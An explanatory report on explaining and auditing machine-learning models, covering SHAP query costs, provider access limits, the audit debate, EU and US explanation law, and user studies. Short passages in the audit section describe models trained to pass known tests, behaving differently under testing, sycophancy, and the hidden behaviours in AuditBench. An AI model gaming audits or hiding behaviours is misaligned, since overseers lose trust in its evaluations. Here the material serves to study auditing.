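People who have a model's weights can run nearly every explanation method on their own hardware and examine any layer. They may still not know what the model was trained on, which makes it harder to choose background data for SHAP and to judge whether a masked input resembles anything from training, although they can test how the model responds to masks. Pythia, the family of small language models in which Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders, is useful for research partly because both its weights and its training data are public.

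### What 100,000 queries buy

Kernel SHAP shows how quickly queries add up. For each coalition, meaning a set of features that keep the applicant's own values, the software runs the model once per background row. With 1,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation therefore takes

$$1{,}000 \times 100 = 100{,}000$$

model evaluations. For ten features, 1,000 coalitions are nearly all of the 1,024 possible ones. For 20 features, they are about 0.1% of them.

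Whether 100,000 queries is a lot depends on where the model runs. A small model processing a million rows per second on a bank's own server would finish in a tenth of a second. The same explanation would take nearly three hours through a remote interface that allows ten queries per second, and it would cost $100 at a tenth of a cent per query. Five reruns to measure the noise floor would cost $500 per applicant.

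Most ways of using fewer queries also change what the scores mean. Using a single baseline instead of 100 background rows reduces the total to 1,000 queries, but the scores then compare the applicant with that baseline rather than with a population. LIME with 5,000 altered copies needs 5,000 queries, and its scores mean something different again. Sampled replies are less of an obstacle here than in the deletion example, because one yes-or-no reply per background row still gives an unbiased estimate of the average for a coalition. With 100 rows, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.05, and fitting the scores to all 1,000 coalitions averages out more of the noise.

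### Whether anyone can repeat the explanation

Explanations of a commercial model depend partly on whether its interface returns probabilities, whether it shows the model's reasoning in full, and whether users can keep querying a fixed version. Providers can set these terms of access separately for each model and change them later, so an analyst should record them along with the date.

When a developer releases only a summary of a model's reasoning, outsiders have trouble interpreting hint tests, which check whether the reasoning mentions a hint that influenced the answer. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or the summariser may have left it out. Outsiders also can't run tests that edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text.

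A model name that always points to the newest version causes problems for any method that needs many queries. If the provider updates the model during a three-hour SHAP run, the scores will describe a mixture of two models. A fixed version avoids this until the provider withdraws it. Outsiders can check for changes by sending the same few inputs at the start and end of a run, but if the model samples its replies, the check has to allow for random variation. Downloaded weights are the best solution because nobody else can change them, though they have to be the same compressed version that the service uses.

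### Why providers hold information back

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) list protecting trade secrets, privacy and security, and point out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system.

Explanations can help outsiders copy a model even when its weights stay private. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient and one output reveal the whole model. Counterfactuals reveal points on the decision boundary. Suppose a bank tells one applicant that she needs an income of £32,000 with her savings of £8,000, and tells another that he needs £28,000 with his £12,000. A rival who knows that the rule is linear can draw a line through the two points and work out that the bank approves applicants whose income plus savings reaches £40,000. Copying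 a deep network takes far more information, but Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities, such as the products of weights and the activations they multiply, may allow someone to reconstruct its parameters. Sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, so a rule that only prohibits sharing weights would block some disclosures that are probably safe and allow others that may expose the model.

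Some explanations also expose other people's data. One method that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested shows a rejected applicant the nearest suitable training example, which is a real person's record unless someone alters it first. SHAP's background rows are real records too, but a bank can use them without showing them to anyone. A provider that controls both the model and its explanations can also produce explanations that make the model look more benign than it is.

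Casper and colleagues think providers can manage most of these risks without limiting auditors to queries. One option is an interface that runs an auditor's analysis on the provider's servers and returns the results without releasing the weights. Another is to have auditors work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are routine in financial auditing, would address much of the remaining risk. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to design an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

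### The dispute over audits

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the findings depend on which ones the auditors think to try. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't tell from outputs alone whether good behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it. Query access also limits them to weaker explanation methods. They can perturb the input, which can misidentify causes, or ask the model for its reasons, which may not match how it produced the answer.

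Their best example concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. To argue that a model doesn't pander to conservatives or liberals, auditors who can only query it have to collect conversations in which it didn't. Auditors with access to its activations, the model's internal state, can check whether a classifier can predict the user's political side from them. If it can't, the model probably has no basis for treating the two groups differently. This would be stronger evidence than a collection of conversations without pandering, though the classifier could also fail because it was too simple or was applied to the wrong layer.

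Cen and Alur compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Each of the first three is compatible with many different models, so none of them shows how the released model behaves. Only the trained model does, and querying it is the least intrusive way to examine it. They therefore consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit.

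They also think auditing a model through queries has advantages. Queries reveal little about the implementation, and auditors can try situations that haven't occurred yet. The same test works when the developer changes the architecture, and it takes little effort to repeat. Auditing a human hiring committee this way would require every member to review a stack of invented applications, and they could easily behave better than usual while doing it.

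Cen and Alur concede that queries don't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. Their own example is a good argument for wider access. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the objective could have asked the company to justify that weight before the harm appeared, while one limited to queries might have taken a long time to notice the pattern.

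Both papers accept that queries are useful and sometimes insufficient, but they disagree about how often auditors need more. Whether queries are enough to explain a model depends on the question. The three lending models rely in different ways on two columns that are identical for every real applicant, so they make the same decisions, and an auditor who has only past decisions can't tell them apart. An auditor who can choose the inputs needs only a single query in which the columns differ. This is a good argument for letting auditors invent cases. But according to Cen and Alur, the rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, allow test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result.

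No query can distinguish the two classifiers whose logits differ by the same amount for every class, but anyone with the weights could see the difference immediately. The difference matters to anyone reading a Grad-CAM map of a single logit, but not to someone who only wants to know what would change the decision.

Two of the claimed advantages of queries also look weaker for explanations than for behaviour. The same SHAP test is not equally fair to every model, because a model trained on masked inputs will handle absent features sensibly and another may not. Cen and Alur also write that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the provider deploys the version that auditors tested and the model behaves the same way during testing as in use.

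European law has since gone beyond queries in some situations. In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, explains that when another company modifies or integrates a high-risk system, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, this duty starts to apply in December 2027, and it is unclear whether queries alone would count as "technical access". When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can also request information and inspect premises, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. These rules help regulators and business customers more than independent researchers, who may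 still only be able to query the model.

### What European law requires

People affected by an automated decision usually have the least access to the model behind it, but the law gives some of them a right to an explanation. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the customer went to court over what that required.

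The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied also suggested her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the company's explanation was true.

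In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit-assessment company must describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that a woman it had assessed could understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could meet that standard.

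The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. A published formula would be perfectly faithful but would still fail, because few customers could use it. A fluent account that doesn't describe the procedure actually applied would also fail, which is a serious problem for a lender that relies on a language model's self-explanations. The judges' suggestion about different data is close to a counterfactual, which a lender can check with a single query. But a counterfactual shows only one way to change the result, and the lender might still have to say which data it used.

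The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. California's privacy law protects companies more, since its section on risk assessments, as Cen and Alur quote it, doesn't require businesses to disclose trade secrets. The European approach resembles tiered access, in which the customer gets a readable explanation and an authority sees enough to check it.

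Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a second right, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. For those decisions, a list of feature scores would not be enough, because it wouldn't show whether, for example, a loan officer followed the model, overruled it or barely looked at it.

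The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendments did not change that date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms for the Act's general provisions. The article covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. The amendments, contained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, it probably has little force before then, though a court could read the provisions differently.

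Even after that date, systems already on the market generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank could therefore use an old model for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR might still require one. Whether retraining or compressing a model counts as a significant change could become an important question.

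The duty to explain decisions falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer that rents a model may have only text access to it, and would then have to do so without being able to compute most attributions. A bank in this position should negotiate the access it needs before signing the contract.

### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons. Lenders generally list no more than four. They don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more helpful.

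The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, published guidance on how it applies to complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position is that lenders can't excuse noncompliance by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Further guidance, in a text from Compliance Alliance, says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, even if those factors would surprise the applicant.

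The CFPB has since withdrawn much of its guidance. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms among the documents affected. The bureau's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the documents' content, and the underlying duty remains. Regulation B changed again in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three main changes, which concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons.

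For this duty, an explanation needs to rank the top few factors accurately, but their exact scores matter much less. Hwang and colleagues found that this ranking can change when SHAP is rerun, so a lender should use enough background rows to keep the reasons in a letter the same from one run to the next.

The reasons given for a rejection can depend on whom the applicant is compared with, and more computation won't settle that choice. For credit scoring systems, the official interpretation of Regulation B accepts a comparison with either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose a rejected applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. If applicants who just passed average 30 and 35, her weakest factor is income. If all applicants average 22 and 40, it is credit history. A rejection letter could accurately give either reason, but the two reasons would lead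 her to work on different things.

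## Whether people can use the explanations

A rejection letter can name the right factors and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do next. Measuring usefulness therefore requires people and a task with right and wrong answers. Four tasks matter most:

| Task | What a test should count |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Correct guesses about the model's answers on new inputs |
| Catch the model's errors | Correct decisions with the explanation, compared with the prediction alone |
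| Find a misleading cue in the training data | Faulty models that users reject and sound models that they accept |
| Decide what to change | Changes that produce the outcome the user wants |

An explanation can help with one task and not another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a language model turned another model's SHAP scores into short stories. People who read the stories understood that model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw scores, but this didn't affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

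*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of an explanation as people's average score on a task with it minus their average score without it. The paper also proves that an ideal decision-maker who has the model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from them. An explanation can therefore help real people only by getting them to use information they would otherwise miss or misjudge.

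Ratings of trust or clarity can't replace these tests, because ratings can rise when performance doesn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, then saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. For the same reason, the 65 students' ratings of maps from adversarially trained networks can't replace a test of performance.

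### How more agreement can mean lower accuracy

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task. A user accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer on such a task means giving the right one. An explanation then makes the model more convincing, and the user accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Over 100 cases:

| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
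|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 78 |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 84 | 94 |

The user agrees with the model more often and makes more mistakes. If $p$ is the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of right answers the user accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$\text{score} = pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

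The effect of the explanation depends on the model as well as the user. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise the user's score from 85% to 86.5%, because the user would have fewer wrong answers to accept. A developer therefore can't assume that an explanation display that worked with one model will work with a less accurate one.

In an experiment similar to this example, Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Its predictions were right in roughly 67–76% of cases. Some people also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

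Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time, a rise of five percentage points in acceptance of both right and wrong answers would improve accuracy by only two points, which is easy to miss.

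### Reviews of many experiments

The most direct summary of the evidence is Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. This meta-analysis combined 33 studies of classification tasks and measured effects in standard deviations of people's performance:

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
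| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point. Most of the benefit in the first row therefore seems to come from the prediction. A study that compares explained predictions with no help can't show whether a gain came from the explanation or from the prediction alone. Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so these figures don't cover that task.

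A larger review seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

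Whether people learn to use explanations well may depend on feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 earlier studies, again comparing people who used AI with the better of the person or the AI alone. People who saw explanations but were never told the correct answers did worse than that baseline by 0.31. Those who also got feedback did better than it by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

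This makes sense, because someone who is never told which predictions were wrong can't learn what an explanation of a wrong prediction looks like. However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 of the 370 results combined it with explanations. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, or feedback may matter less than the re-analysis suggests.

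### Where explanations helped

Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME heatmaps, which highlight influential words, raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than two points.

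People were poor at spotting fake reviews without help, so explanations could add more there than in judging whether a review was positive, which people could already do. Developers could check in advance how much explanations could add by testing people without them and seeing how much useful information they miss.

But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Most of the heatmaps' benefit may therefore not have come from LIME's choice of words. Any highlighting might make people read more carefully, or trust a model that was more accurate than they were.

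In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 1,150 people studied a few examples of an image classifier's output and then predicted its output for new images. People who had studied uninformative explanations predicted worse than people who had seen none. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of having something extra on the screen.

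Asking people to think before they accept an answer may also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. That result does not show what the explanations would have done without the reflection.

### Finding a misleading cue

Catching a single error is different from discovering that a model relies on the wrong thing. The best-known test of the latter is in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, ICLR 2022).

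They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They then added the same artefact to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class. Normal networks had to score below 10% for every artefact and class.

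For the hospital tag, they compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Bone age: gradient | Bone age: integrated gradients | Dog breeds: gradient | Dog breeds: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, tag-reliant network, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Tagged image, normal network, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
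| Untagged image, tag-reliant against normal network | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but on dog photographs they highlighted it about as strongly when the network ignored it (second row). A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

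The third row simulates a user who has only ordinary images and doesn't know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. They treat scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ, which makes the support for their conclusion less clear. But a real user has no normal network to compare with, and a difference would not reveal its cause. Some of the difference could also come from the networks' random seeds.

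Other kinds of explanation had a similar limitation. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but its scores for six clinical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the problem. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, ranked tagged images highly if the user started from a tagged image.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". Some participants were warned about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings:

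| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Artefact model, no warning | Artefact model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. But even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, while the normal model's rating stayed at 4. These explanations seem to have made people somewhat more suspicious of the faulty model, though not enough to stop its release.

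### What later work changed

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply published the same year, proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the artefact is unknown. According to its title, some explanations "may be effective" in this situation. This makes the negative result less general, but measuring how much information explanations contain does not show that people will find it.

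More recent work relies less on people inspecting maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises image-by-image inspection for assuming that people can see the cue, and proposes an automated audit instead. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations without labels or a defined task. For example, it found that a model linked smiling faces with "good person".

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests an automatic alarm for classifiers that use both images and text. The alarm goes off when a prediction depends unusually heavily on one of them. It caught every case that relied on a planted image marker and 73.8% of those that relied on a planted line of text, with no false alarms. A more sensitive setting caught 81.0% of the text cases but raised false alarms on 4.4% of clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The test groups had only 10 to 15 inputs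 each, so the false-alarm rates are rough.

These tools could remove the need to guess the artefact in advance, but someone still has to interpret their results. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated language models with hidden behaviours, and tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to improve its conclusions. Which tools helped also depended on how the developers had trained each model.

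### Presentation, timing and users

A developer who has chosen an explanation method still has to decide how much of its output to show. Guo and colleagues tested this by having a language model, standing in for human users, use sparse autoencoder features to tell whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features in theory contained nearly all the useful information, but accuracy kept rising when more were shown. It improved by 2 percentage points with three features, 3 with four and 4 with five. People might be more easily overwhelmed by extra features than a language model is.

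The timing of the AI's answer may matter more than the explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people AI advice with collecting their judgement independently and then combining it with the AI's. Combining independent judgements was more accurate than showing advice in ten datasets, and it mostly beat advice with explanations too. One likely reason is that people who haven't seen the AI's answer can't copy its mistakes. However, they also can't use the explanation to correct their own mistakes.

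Evidence on how expertise affects the benefit people get from AI is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 medical articles, found that expert clinicians may benefit less from AI than non-experts, and that explanations could increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because crowdworkers may differ from other people in motivation as well as knowledge. A test on crowdworkers is therefore a poor guide to how doctors will use the same display.

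Time pressure plausibly makes explanations harder to use, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, reports that many found SHAP values hard to interpret, and that poorly designed explanations could add to their mental workload in urgent situations. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people took much longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. The timer started only once the full text had appeared, so the true delay was even longer. A hospital should therefore test explanations under realistic deadlines and count the extra time as a disadvantage.

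Users also need to be able to act on what they read. The 14 critical-care experts interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* valued explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable, although the study collected only opinions and did not measure performance. Telling a rejected loan applicant how much more she would need to save is more useful than giving her a list that ranks savings as her weakest factor. If her age decided the result, neither explanation would help her change it, although either might help her challenge the decision.

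Counterfactual explanations are designed to help people choose what to change to get a different decision. Their average effect in Haag's meta-analysis was −0.02, but this is weak evidence against them because the studies asked people to classify cases instead. A fairer test would give loan applicants different explanations, let them choose a change they could realistically make, and count how many would then get the loan.
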